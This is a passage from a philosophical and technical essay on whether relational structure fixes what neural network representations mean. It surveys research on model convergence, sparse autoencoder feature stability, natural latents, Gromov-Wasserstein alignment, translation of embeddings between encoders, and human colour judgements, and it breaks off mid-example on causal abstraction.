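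Average agreement on neighbours fell to 39% of its original level at τ = 0.1 and to 6% at τ = 0.01, and agreement on trees fell about as much. The advantage of larger models also shrank, which is more informative than the fall itself, since any stricter test would lower the scores. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and over the whole set, but much less on distances.

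The claim about the whole set is the weaker part of this conclusion. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links shared by the vision and language models. Tree overlap is therefore mostly overlap between nearest neighbours (k = 1). In the four photographs, only the link between the dog and the truck does not join an item to its nearest neighbour. Models agreed on such links more often than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grows with size.

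The two models differ mostly in which pairs are farther apart, and no change of scale can remove that difference. Shi and colleagues tested whether the models differed only in scale, as a structuralist might hope. One model could, for example, stretch long distances but keep all distances in the same order. They fitted one model's squared distances to the other's, first with a straight line and then with any curve that preserves order. The curve explained only about a tenth of one percent more of the difference between the models.

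### Broad categories and fine distinctions

Koepke and colleagues argue that 1,024 pictures are too few to test more than broad agreement. If a small collection contains only two cars, each may be the other's nearest neighbour in any reasonable model. In a collection of millions, a car's nearest neighbour in a vision model may be a car photographed from the same angle, while its caption's nearest neighbour in a language model may be one that mentions the same make, so the two models' neighbours can differ even when both are reasonable.

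When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap among ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement between models of the same kind, such as two vision models, stayed stable. They also found that better language models agree more with vision models, but that this trend levels off for recent models. Overlap also fell when a picture could have several captions.

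Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse at least partly to a change in what the score measures. The ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of a collection of 1,024, but less than a millionth of a collection of 15 million. If the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the collection, the overlap stays roughly stable, as Koepke and colleagues had also found.

This explains the numbers, but structuralists still have a problem, because fine distinctions depend on the relations among very similar items, and vision and language models differ in those relations. A match on the closest 1% may be enough to pair animals with animals but is unlikely to distinguish a beagle from a foxhound. Fine structure can recur when two networks have the same architecture and training data. Shi and colleagues compared Pythia models that differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial weights, and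 the overlap between the models hardly changed as the collection grew from the captions of 256 pictures to those of 16,384.

### Networks that have learned nothing

The similarity of trained networks might come from their architecture rather than from anything they learned. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested this with 14 language models and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Versions of the models with random weights averaged a CKA of 0.864 with one another, while the trained versions averaged 0.612.

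Chance agreement between wide layers might inflate these CKA scores, but it can't explain the same pattern in neighbour overlap. With k = 5, the overlap was 0.592 for the untrained models and 0.435 for the trained ones, while chance would give less than 0.01. Presumably an untrained language model's activations still preserve some similarities between inputs, such as in length or wording, and models of similar design preserve them in similar ways.

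Usama and Chang conclude that training makes models less alike, and that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and data statistics. Trained models do have lower similarity scores overall, but the remaining similarity may not be the same one that was there at the start. Training could replace a shared structure based on wording with a less uniform one based on meaning. Comparing the models on sentences that mean the same but have few words in common would help test this. It is also unclear how far the result applies to pictures and captions, where the two networks receive very different inputs. A high score between trained language models is still poor evidence of shared concepts unless untrained models score lower.

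Usama and Chang also found that the trained models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). One would expect the opposite if the models were alike because they represented reality accurately, and the opposite did occur in mathematics. Similarity varied much more with the stage of processing. They divided each model at the layer where a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations, could first predict whether the answer would be correct. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it.

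### What convergence is allowed to ignore

A claim that networks converge must specify which differences between them to ignore. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the Platonic hypothesis as convergence "up to some transform", which could be a rotation, a change of scale or something more drastic. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that whether the hypothesis is true depends on this choice. Kornblith and colleagues proved that if any reversible linear transformation is allowed, including unequal stretching, sufficiently wide networks will nearly always count as the same. If only rotations, reflections and shifts are allowed, all distances must agree exactly, which is too much to expect from networks with different widths and training objectives.

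Whether two networks share a structure depends on which relation we choose, as the four photographs show. Suppose a second network's similarities are the squares of those in the second table, so that 0.8 becomes 0.64 and 0.1 becomes 0.01. Both networks have the same nearest neighbours and the same spanning tree, because squaring keeps the similarities in the same order. But their CKA is below 1, because the two tables are not proportional.

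Structuralists can't simply choose the relation on which networks agree best, because a relation that ignores more detail rules out fewer matchings. Only the correct matching preserves all six similarities in that table, but if we keep only each item's nearest neighbour, the eight symmetries of the first table return, so the cat could again be matched with the truck. Longer lists of neighbours in a larger collection may be irregular enough to prevent this, but whether anyone can match two real networks this way is a separate question.

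Yao and colleagues note that two representations can have the same structure on one set of inputs and differ on others, so a claim of convergence must also specify which inputs it covers. A dog detector and a fluffiness detector, for instance, may differ only on unusual inputs such as a hairless dog. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that language models and models that turn text into vectors agree more about frequent words than about rare ones. They suggest that the networks were trained on too few examples of rare words to place them precisely.

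### Whether the same features come back

So far the items in the structure have been inputs, such as photographs and sentences, but interpretability researchers usually make claims about features. Bangachev and colleagues give a reason to think that networks share features. They assume that each object has a few attributes, each attribute has a direction in activation space, and an object's activation is roughly a weighted sum of its attributes' directions. The similarity of two objects then depends mainly on which attributes they share and how heavily the network weights each one.

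Two networks could agree about which attributes objects have but weight them differently. A dog and a wolf share so many attributes that they would be close together in both networks. A dog and a fluffy rug share little besides fluffiness, so the distance between them would depend on how heavily each network weights fluffiness. This would explain why networks agree about neighbours more than about distances. In support, Bangachev and colleagues report that features extracted with sparse autoencoders often agree better across networks than the original activations do.

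A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of directions and reconstructs each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers treat each direction as a feature. Training starts from random weights, so they can repeat it from different ones and check whether the same features return. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Each had 16,384 features and used 64 of them for each activation. They counted a feature as returning if another autoencoder had a direction whose cosine with it was at least 0.7, an angle of at most about 46 degrees. Two random directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions are almost never that close.

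On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. Most features reappeared in nearly all of them or, less often, in almost none. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the language model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Automatic descriptions of unstable features often mentioned word fragments or punctuation, while stable features more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

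Individual unstable features changed direction from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space, so they were not simply noise. Similarly, two surveyors can describe every point in a field, one by its distance north and east and the other by its distance north-east and north-west. Both descriptions are complete, and nothing about the field makes one better than the other. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in artificial data, where autoencoders found the right region but not the individual features the researchers had built into the data.

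The proportion of stable features also depends on the researcher's settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable when the autoencoder used 64 features at a time, 56% when it used 128, and almost none when it used 256. Statistics from a single run predicted fairly well which features would be stable, so researchers may not have to train many autoencoders. The proportion also depends on the definition of stability. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) includes a stricter criterion, which counts a feature as shared only if the directions that detect it and the directions that reconstruct it both match.

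For a structuralist, unstable features are a more basic problem than disagreement about distances. If different analyses divide the same activations into different items, there is no single structure of features in which an item could have a place. One solution is to use whole regions as items. This seems right in a case Yao and colleagues mention, where a network arranges the days of the week in a circle and no single direction is enough to represent them. Another solution is to use only the stable features. But most of the evidence about stability comes from repeated analyses of one network, which is an easier test than finding the same features in two networks. A stable feature may also lack the content its label suggests, since a feature that detects fluffiness could appear in every run and still be labelled as something else.

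### When translation is guaranteed

All this evidence concerns what networks happen to share. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent's concepts must be translatable into another's. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same observations. Each model may contain latents, which are unobserved variables that the agent uses to explain its observations. For example, the temperature of a gas can explain why distant parts of it behave alike.

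Let X₁ and X₂ be two observations, such as the detailed states of two distant parts of a gas, and let Λ be a latent. Wentworth and Lorell call Λ natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ provides no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

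Temperature meets both conditions, at least approximately. Two distant parts of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature, which can be worked out from either part. Once the temperature is known, the molecules in one part give no further information about those in the other.

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, and that each agent's latent satisfies mediation. Alice can then be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. Naturalness is enough because X₁ and X₂ both contain the value of Alice's latent, by redundancy, and Bob's latent contains everything the two observations have in common, by mediation. His latent must therefore contain the value of hers.

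Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. This satisfies mediation trivially, since X₁ can't provide any further information about X₂ once it is known. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ too, and these two requirements together are redundancy. If the conditions hold only approximately, the theorem's conclusion also holds approximately.

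The translation may work in only one direction. If Bob's latent consists of the gas's temperature plus the position of every molecule in one part of it, he can work out Alice's latent, but she can't work out his. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

This is a stronger result than any measurement of similarity could provide, but it doesn't support the view that relations alone fix content. The agents have to agree on what X₁ and X₂ are, so the observations serve as anchors. The theorem also doesn't constrain distances. Alice could record temperature in Celsius and Bob in a code that scrambles the order of the values, and each latent would still be a function of the other. Networks could therefore share natural latents even if the distances between their representations differ. But a researcher who knew a translation existed would still have to find it, and it might not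 correspond to any direction in the activations.

The assumption of equal predictions is also demanding. A weak language model and a strong one assign different probabilities to the same text, and a vision model doesn't predict text. Wentworth and Lorell weaken the assumption by requiring agents to agree only about X₁ and X₂, not about everything they observe.

Natural latents also don't always exist. For example, suppose X₁ and X₂ are the left and right halves of animal photographs. Either half is often enough to tell that the animal is a dog, so "dog" comes close to satisfying redundancy. But it fails mediation, because the halves also share coat colour, breed and lighting. A latent that included all of these might satisfy mediation, but it might then fail redundancy, since the half with the tail may not reveal the breed.

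## Whether structure alone can match concepts across systems

The concepts in two networks may correspond even if nobody knows which concept matches which. Researchers debating convergence largely avoided this problem because they knew the pairing from the start. If structuralists are right, researchers should also be able to recover an unknown pairing from the distances between concepts alone.

### Gromov-Wasserstein alignment

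Suppose we have a table of distances D for the items in one system and another table D′ for the items in a second system, with the rows of both in unknown order. A common way to match them is Gromov-Wasserstein alignment, which means searching for the matching that changes the distances least. The quantity to minimise is

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ,

where the sum runs over all items i and j in the first system and all items k and l in the second. Every item starts with the same weight, and Γᵢₖ is the part of item i's weight that goes to item k. The penalty is large when i and j are far apart but their partners k and l are close together, or the reverse. Nothing in the formula refers to what the items are.

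For example, let the first system have items A, B and C with distances AB = 3, AC = 4 and BC = 5, and let the second have X, Y and Z with XY = 5, XZ = 3 and YZ = 4. Matching A with Z, B with X and C with Y preserves all three distances, so the penalty is zero. If we match A with X and B with Z instead, AC = 4 corresponds to XY = 5 and BC = 5 corresponds to YZ = 4. Each item has a weight of 1/3 and the sum counts every pair twice, so the penalty is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/9 = 4/9. If the two triangles were isosceles, two matchings would have a penalty of zero.

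With three items, we can check all six possible matchings. Ten items have 3,628,800 and 93 have about 10¹⁴⁴, so for larger collections a computer has to start from a guess and improve it step by step.

### When only one matching fits

The isosceles triangle fails because it has a symmetry, and Syrota and colleagues proved that symmetry is the only thing that can go wrong in this way, given certain assumptions. The data (all photographs of faces, say) must lie near a smooth, connected surface of limited size within the space of all possible observations. Each model must give every point on this surface its own representation, and small changes in one must correspond to small changes in the other. The two models are then like two maps of one territory. Write fₐ for the function that takes a representation in model a to the data point it comes from, and f_b for the same function in model b.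 The correct matching A takes a representation in a to its data point, and then to that data point's representation in b:

A = f_b⁻¹ ∘ fₐ.

A symmetry of the data is a rearrangement S that preserves all the distances and the density. For every symmetry S, the map f_b⁻¹ ∘ S ∘ fₐ preserves everything that A preserves, and every map that preserves the distances and the density has this form. So A is the only candidate exactly when the data's only symmetry is the one that moves nothing.

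Syrota and colleagues illustrate this with data on the surface of a sphere. If the data cover the sphere evenly, any rotation or reflection is a symmetry, and the correct matching is one of infinitely many that fit. If the data instead cluster around the North Pole, the only remaining symmetries are rotations about the polar axis and reflections in planes containing that axis. A second, smaller cluster away from the poles rules out the rotations and leaves a single reflection, in the plane through the centres of both clusters and the sphere. A third cluster away from that plane rules out this reflection too, leaving only the correct matching.

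The cities can be as small as we like. On any surface that meets the assumptions, an arbitrarily small change can remove all the symmetries of a distribution, and no sufficiently small change can then restore any of them. In this sense, almost all distributions allow only one matching. This helps structuralists because it makes the perfectly symmetric table of two animals and two vehicles a special case.

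The theorem assumes that both models represent the same data, so it does not address the other threat to structuralism, which is that entirely different contents might fit the same structure.

It also matters whether the two models encoded the same observations. If they did, and only the order of the rows differs, the matching is almost certain to be unique even for the evenly covered sphere, because the distances among a few hundred random points will all differ. In experiments on the sphere, Syrota and colleagues recovered the correct rotation exactly from shuffled samples. With two independent samples, they came within 5 degrees of it for the sphere with three cities, but had large errors for the even sphere and the sphere with one city with every setting they tried. An experiment that only shuffles the items is therefore an easier test of structuralism than one that gives the two systems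 different items.

### Distances that two models share

All of this requires distances to match across the two models, which they may not do even if the models represent the same things. For example, one model might place pictures of a grey square at brightness 0, 1, 2 and 3 at the points 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, while another places them at 0, 1, 4 and 9. Both keep all the information about brightness. The first two pictures are 1 apart in both models, but the last two are 1 apart in the first model and 5 apart in the second, so no rotation or change of scale can make the ordinary (Euclidean) distances match.

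Syrota and colleagues avoid this by measuring distances with the pullback metric. For a model that can reconstruct a picture from its representation, the pullback distance between two representations is, roughly, how much the reconstructed picture changes along the shortest path from one to the other. Going from the third grey square to the fourth changes the brightness by 1, so both models now give a distance of 1. In general,

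d(z, z′) = length of the shortest path from f(z) to f(z′) along the surface of the data,

and this doesn't depend on how the model has stretched its own space.

In practice, pullback distances agree across networks much more closely than Euclidean distances do. Syrota and colleagues trained networks to compress and reconstruct pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing, using different assumptions (priors) about how the compressed representations are distributed. Between networks with different priors, pullback distances correlated above 0.97, but Euclidean distances correlated at only 0.71 for digits and 0.61 for clothing. The researchers then matched such networks using samples with no pictures in common. Among 10,000 test pictures, their method ranked the correct match first 96% of the time for digits and 87% for clothing. The best other method that used no pairs or labels reached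 57% and 7%. Even a rigid map fitted to the correct pairs reached only 51% and 7%, so a better search using Euclidean distances would hardly have helped.

They also matched models of lung-cell gene activity that had been trained on entirely separate sets of cells. Of 10,000 new cells, they matched up to 38% to the same cell's representation in the other model, and about 90% to a cell of the same type.

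These results use pullback distance, which is not a relation among a network's internal states alone. It measures change in the picture (or, for the cells, in the predicted gene activity), so it ties the internal states to something outside the network. In effect, it anchors the distance relation instead of particular items. Someone with the first network's decoder, which turns representations into pictures, and the second network's encoder, which turns pictures into representations, could even find a representation's partner directly by decoding it and encoding the result. Structuralists who want the content to come from inside the network can't rely on this distance, and the Euclidean distances inside these networks would not have been enough to match their representations.

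### A unique answer can be hard to find

Even if only one matching is best, the search may not find it. Each step lowers the penalty, but the search can stop at a matching that no small change improves, even though the best matching has a lower penalty.

People in photographs, for example, face left about as often as they face right, so flipping every photograph changes the distribution of the data only slightly. Syrota and colleagues tried 35 matchings between networks trained on photographs of celebrities, and 28 succeeded. In all seven failures, the search matched faces to their mirror images. It ranked the mirror image first for 87% to 99% of the test faces and the correct face first for at most 11%. The data had no exact symmetry and the correct matching was unique, but the mirrored one was almost as good, and a few thousand samples weren't enough to separate them reliably.

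One remedy is to first match items using only the distribution of each item's distances to the others, ignoring which item is at which distance. This distinguishes an item with many close neighbors from an outlier. The matching problem becomes much easier, with no suboptimal solutions where the search could get stuck, and the result is a good starting point for the full search. Starting this way fixed three of the ten celebrity matchings that had failed without it.

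### Digits without names

The simplest test of structuralism on networks is Francesco Lässig's *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*. Lässig trained small networks to classify images of handwritten digits. Each network had ten output neurons, one for each digit, and each output neuron had 50 weights connecting it to the layer below. For each network, Lässig computed the cosine similarity between the weights of every pair of output neurons, which gave a ten-by-ten table. One might expect digits that look alike, such as 4 and 9, to have similar weights.

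Lässig built a reference by averaging the tables of five networks whose neurons were in a known order. For each of ten other networks, Lässig then scrambled the output neurons and searched all 3,628,800 possible orderings for the one that brought the network's table closest to the reference. In networks trained with dropout, which randomly switched off 20% of the neurons in the middle layers at each training step, the search identified every output neuron correctly. It identified 38% in networks with ordinary training and 12% in untrained networks, where guessing would give 10%.

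Lässig also repeated the search with fewer neurons from the dropout networks. With two neurons, the result was exactly at chance, because two items have only one similarity between them and swapping them leaves it unchanged. The advantage over chance grew with every neuron added, as structuralists would predict. The method also worked well when the reference and test networks had middle layers of different sizes.

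The 38% is harder for a structuralist to explain. Networks with and without dropout classified digits almost equally well, so a neuron for 7 detected sevens about as well in a network without dropout. Yet in those networks, many wrong orderings fitted the reference nearly as well as the right one. This might be because each network's table is nearly symmetric, or because tables vary a lot between networks. In either case, if similarities among the last layer's weights fix what the neurons represent, two networks that give the same answers to the same images could represent different things. It seems more reasonable to say that these were the wrong relations to look at and that similarities among activations might have done better, but that means choosing the relations after seeing which ones give the right answer.

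### From text to text

Text encoders turn a passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Companies store embeddings in databases to make documents searchable. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who has stolen such a database and doesn't know which encoder produced the embeddings. The attacker can run a different encoder on any text, but doesn't have both encoders' embeddings for any passage.

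Their method, vec2vec, trains a translator between the two spaces along with a second network that classifies embeddings as translated or genuine. It adjusts the translator until the second network can't distinguish the two kinds. Training also penalises the translator if an embedding doesn't return to its starting point after being translated to the other space and back, or if translation changes the dot products between embeddings. For one pair of encoders, removing either penalty lowered the accuracy from 91% to about zero.

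Jha and colleagues trained each translator on embeddings of two separate sets of a million passages. They then translated new embeddings and checked whether the correct match was the closest of 8,192 candidates. This was true for 82% to 100% of the passages, depending on the encoders. Some of the encoders were built on the same underlying model, so their embeddings were already compatible without translation. But the figures were just as high for pairs of encoders whose untranslated embeddings almost never matched.

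Performance fell when the texts were unlike those used in training. For encoders built on different models, the correct match ranked first for between 1% and 60% of medical records, depending on the pair of encoders. Results for translation to and from CLIP, which was trained on images as well as text, ranged from about 0% to 72%.

The method is also unstable, and Jha and colleagues reported the best of several training runs. Choosing the best run is fair only if an attacker could recognise it without knowing the right answers. *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) instead reports averages over runs and pairs of encoders. On average, 41% of the candidates were closer to a translated embedding than its true partner was, compared with 50% for random guessing.

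Simpler methods have since solved this problem. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) clusters the embeddings in each space and computes the similarities among the cluster centres. It matches the two small tables of similarities to get a rough correspondence, uses that to estimate a rotation from one space to the other, and then improves the rotation in further rounds. Schnaus and colleagues used a similar method on ten pairs of text encoders, and the share of candidates closer than the true partner was zero to four decimal places.

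This is probably the best result so far for structuralists. A rotation preserves every similarity, so the encoders must already have had nearly the same relational structure, and that structure must have been irregular enough to allow only one matching. That irregularity was not guaranteed, because many encoders learn by a method that pushes embeddings to spread out evenly over a sphere, and Syrota and colleagues point out that a perfectly even spread would make the matching impossible to identify. The embeddings of these encoders are evidently uneven enough to avoid this problem.

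But the encoders were all trained to capture the meaning of text, and the passages came from one source. Shared structure is therefore less surprising here than it would be between a system trained on pictures and one trained on text.

### From pictures to text

Schnaus and colleagues also tried to match seven vision models with three language models. They fitted a rotation to unpaired pictures and captions, then tested it on pictures whose captions they knew. On average, 15.4% of captions were closer to a picture than its own caption was, compared with 50% for random guessing. For CLIP, which learned from 400 million pictures paired with captions, the figure is 0.06%.

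The pictures and captions came from one dataset, so the method could have exploited a hidden pairing between them. To rule this out, the researchers took the captions from a different dataset, in which no caption described any of the pictures. The score worsened to 0.236 but was still far from random.

The match recovers mostly broad categories. Schnaus and colleagues mapped pictures into the language models' spaces and chose the nearest of ten class names, such as "dog" or "truck". On average, this was right for 47% of the pictures, compared with 10% by chance. When they used the match to generate pictures from captions, the pictures usually showed the right kind of object and scene but often lacked finer details.

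A structuralist could accept this and say that the contents match only roughly too. A picture of a beagle shows its exact colouring and posture, while its caption may read only "a dog on a lawn", so perhaps the vision model's concept of a dog differs slightly from the language model's. This reply is consistent, but it weakens structuralism considerably, because a researcher could then use structure to label a vision model's features only by broad category.

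A few known pairs improve the match greatly. With up to 20 captioned pictures, Schnaus and colleagues' method matched one vision model to one language model with an error 14 to 28 times lower than that of the best competing method given the same pairs. A handful of examples was also enough for GPT-3 in the rotated colour space. Structure can contain most of the information needed for a match, but a few known pairs can still turn a rough match into a good one.

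Another problem, a practical one, is that an alignment method always returns some matching, even between systems that have nothing in common. Schnaus and colleagues found that the CKA score of two spaces predicts fairly well how successful the match will be, explaining 69% of the variation across pairs from seven scientific fields. But computing CKA requires paired items, and they know of no reliable way to tell from unpaired data alone whether two spaces are similar enough to align.

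### Is my red your red?

*Is my "red" your "red"?* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to an old question about people. The researchers asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of them probably red-green colour-blind, to judge how similar pairs of colours are. The 93 colours formed thousands of pairs and each person judged at most 162, so the researchers pooled the judgements of 128 people at a time. They then matched the groups by Gromov-Wasserstein alignment, without using the colours' identities. They ran the search 200 times for each pair of groups and kept the result with the lowest penalty, which can be selected without knowing the correct matches.

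The table gives the averages over 20 random choices of groups.

| Groups compared | Right colour ranked first | Right colour in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 5.4% |

Noise in the judgements can't easily explain the failure to match typical with colour-blind groups, because the colour-blind groups matched each other at least as well as the typical ones did. RSA would have shown this failure less clearly, since the distances for a typical and a colour-blind group correlated at 0.66, which many researchers would call substantial. Kawakita and colleagues think the cause is a local difference, since reds and greens lie close together for the colour-blind groups and far apart for the typical ones.

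*Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023), an earlier paper by four of the five researchers, compared people with language models. The researchers gave the models pairs of colours as hex codes (six-character codes for amounts of red, green and blue) and asked for similarity ratings. GPT-4's ratings matched those of people with typical vision for 91% of the colours, and the older GPT-3.5's ratings matched for 12%. As a control, the researchers compared the human ratings with distances in LAB, a standard colour space designed to reflect human vision. LAB's correlation with the human ratings was 0.71, close to GPT-4's 0.77, but only 4% of its colours matched.

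People matched GPT-4 better than they matched each other, probably because this study pooled the judgements of all 426 people and GPT-4 rated every pair five times, so both tables contained less noise. A matching rate therefore depends on how much data there is, which makes comparing rates between studies risky.

These results count against the red-green swap that Lyre's view rules out. Such a swap could leave every relation among colours unchanged only if the structure of colour experience had a symmetry that exchanges red and green. If similarity judgements reflect that structure, the matches suggest that it has no such symmetry, or at least that no symmetric rearrangement of the colours fits as well as the correct match.

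They show much less about whether people's experiences are the same. The philosopher Keith Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, objects to inferring the same experience from the same structure. Language models can produce colour similarities that match those of people, but it doesn't follow that they have conscious experiences of colour. Kawakita and colleagues also say that a structural match is necessary for two people to have the same experiences but may not be sufficient, and they too use language models as an example.

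A structuralist about experience can answer Allen by claiming only that if two systems have experiences, structure determines which ones. Structure then doesn't explain why a system has experiences, but explaining that was never the view's main purpose. A second point in Allen's article is harder to answer, that a difference in one place changes the relations throughout the structure. If a colour's identity consists in its relations to all the others, then people who see red differently from me must also see blue and yellow at least slightly differently, because their blue is at a different distance from their red. Some structuralists would accept this, but it makes it very unlikely that any two people have exactly the same experiences.

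In *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, a response to a related study of children, Bosten and Franklin (2025) say it is unclear what colour similarity judgements reveal about experience. They also show that greater noise in younger children's answers could explain the apparent differences between ages. Kawakita and colleagues acknowledge that people may rely partly on their knowledge of colour words when they compare two colours. The match is also between groups of people. Masafumi Oizumi, one of the researchers, says in University of Tokyo's *Is my red your red?* (2025) that they could say nothing about differences between individuals, which would take thousands of judgements from each person.

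### Where the labels come from

In all these experiments, someone already knew what the items in at least one system were. Lässig knew which neuron stood for which digit in the five reference networks. An attacker using vec2vec can learn that a stolen embedding concerns a particular disease, but only by comparing the translated embedding with the known encoder's embedding of the disease's name. Schnaus and colleagues gave pictures class names that a language model had already processed.

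This suggests an objection to the structuralist's reading of the results. Let σ(i) be the item in the reference system that matches item i, and let ℓ be the list of labels for the reference system. The method then gives item i the label ℓ(σ(i)). The distances determine σ but have no influence on ℓ. Suppose the labels on Lässig's reference networks had been reversed, with 9 written for 0, 8 for 1 and so on. The search would have found the same matching with the same fit, but every detector of sevens would have been labelled a detector of twos. The accuracy would have fallen from 100% to 0% without any change in a network. So the experiment shows that neurons about sevens have a recognisable place in the structure, which identifies them only if the reference system is already correctly labelled. It can't show that the structure makes them about sevens.

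The labels on the reference networks were correct because of how those networks were trained. A neuron was the 7 neuron because it was trained to be active when the image showed a 7. Rival theories of content appeal to this kind of fact about causes and use.

Structuralists can reply that the objection confuses a content with the word for it. We need a dictionary to translate a text from an unknown language into English, but the text had a meaning before the dictionary existed. Similarly, the reference networks may be needed only to tell us that the content in this place is the one we call "seven". Lässig makes a related reply to the charge that the method is an external decoder. Reading a file as a JPEG image depends on a convention, and the same bits could be read as music. The search through orderings, by contrast, finds a pattern that exists in the networks whether or not anyone looks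 for it.

This reply is right that the need for labels doesn't refute structuralism, because any theory of content has to use words to say what a content is. But the comparison with a text also supports the other side, since most people think the text has its meaning because of how its writers used the words, and a dictionary records that use.

A bolder reply is that a large enough structure would make the labelled reference unnecessary. The search relied on the assumption that the ten neurons stood for digits, but Lässig found that a separate classifier could identify from a network's last layer whether the network had learned digits or clothing, with 99.8% accuracy for dropout networks. Perhaps a decoder trained on many kinds of networks could identify the subject matter too. However, that classifier was also trained on networks with known labels, and it only had to distinguish two subjects.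 A decoder for a thousand subjects would need labelled examples of each one.

Instead of using a labelled network, a structuralist could match the similarities among the ten neurons to the visual similarities among the digits. This would be a real advance, but the relation would still need an anchor, as with the four photographs.

None of the experiments can settle the dispute because the matched systems had similar causes as well as similar structures, as with the recordings from visual cortex. To tell which theory is right, we need systems with the same structure but different causes.

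Two networks can have the same relational structure even when the directions it matches represent different concepts. Suppose a simple image classifier is trained on photographs of faces, and a second is trained on their mirror images, with its starting weights mirrored so that each pixel's weight moves with the pixel. If the training is otherwise identical, the second network's activations for a mirrored photograph will be exactly the same as the first network's activations for the original, from the first layer onward. All distances and similarities among the activations will therefore be the same too. If this structure has no symmetry, there is only one perfect matching, and it pairs a direction that is active for faces turned to the left in one network with a direction that is active for faces turned to the right in the other. Pullback distances would not help, because mirroring two photographs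 doesn't change how much they differ.

A causal theorist would say that the two directions have different contents. A structuralist has to say either that they have the same content, perhaps "turned to one side", or that the content depends partly on which photographs activate the direction. If it depends on the photographs, the structuralist has given up the claim that relations among internal states are enough. If the two directions have the same content, an engineer would need some other way to find out which faces the network will respond to, such as showing it one.

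## Whether probes and interventions go beyond structure

A few labelled photographs are enough to tell the two mirrored face classifiers apart, although the distances among their activations are identical. Interpretability researchers seldom work from distances alone. They also use labelled inputs, effects on outputs and, more recently, descriptions in words. Each of these can serve as an anchor by tying an internal state to something outside the relational structure. These anchors add information, but they may not add enough to single out one interpretation.

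### Labels, effects and words

A probe adds labels to a network's activations. Researchers show the network inputs whose labels they know, such as sentences that are or aren't about sport, record an activation h for each, and look for weights w and a constant b such that w·h + b is positive for the sentences about sport and negative for the rest. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment by Chalnev in which linear probes like this classified activations better than a model that had learned to describe the same activations in words. But a probe can't distinguish between two labels that agree on all the inputs the researchers chose, such as "dog" and "fluffy" when every dog in the photographs is fluffy and nothing else is.

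Interventions also measure how changing an activation affects the network's output. Researchers may steer the network by adding a vector to an activation, or patch it by replacing part of an activation with the same part from another input. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) patched Pythia-1B, a small language model, to study subject-verb agreement. After "the key next to the counter" the model should continue with "is", and after "the keys next to the counter" with "are". Copying one part of the activation between sentences with singular and plural subjects changed which verb form the model favoured. The best layer scored 4.3 on a measure of how much more probable the new form became relative to the old one.

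Other methods use language to describe what activations represent. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a language model to take the original model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The training questions had known answers, such as whether a film review was positive. They then tested these oracles on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is weaker evidence than a mention, because, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out, a concept can be present in an activation even when the oracle doesn't mention it.

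Yao and colleagues explain why the direction found with a probe and the direction used for steering are different mathematical objects, although researchers often treat them as the same. Suppose that a network has two neurons, and that the probe's weights and the steering vector are both (1, 1). Doubling the first neuron's values and halving the weights that later layers apply to it leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. But the steering vector must then become (2, 1) to have the same effect as before, and the probe must become (0.5, 1) to give the same readings. Their cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.8. So when a probe and a steering vector point the same way, this may reflect the units of measurement rather than the network.

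### Comparing a network with an algorithm

A claim that a state represents something usually concerns both which inputs produce the state and what effects it has. Causal abstraction tests both together by mapping the network's states onto the variables of a simpler algorithm, then checking whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching state in the network.

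For example, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 to add three numbers, X, Y and Z. It might do so by first computing P = X + Y and then adding Z. One could test this as follows:

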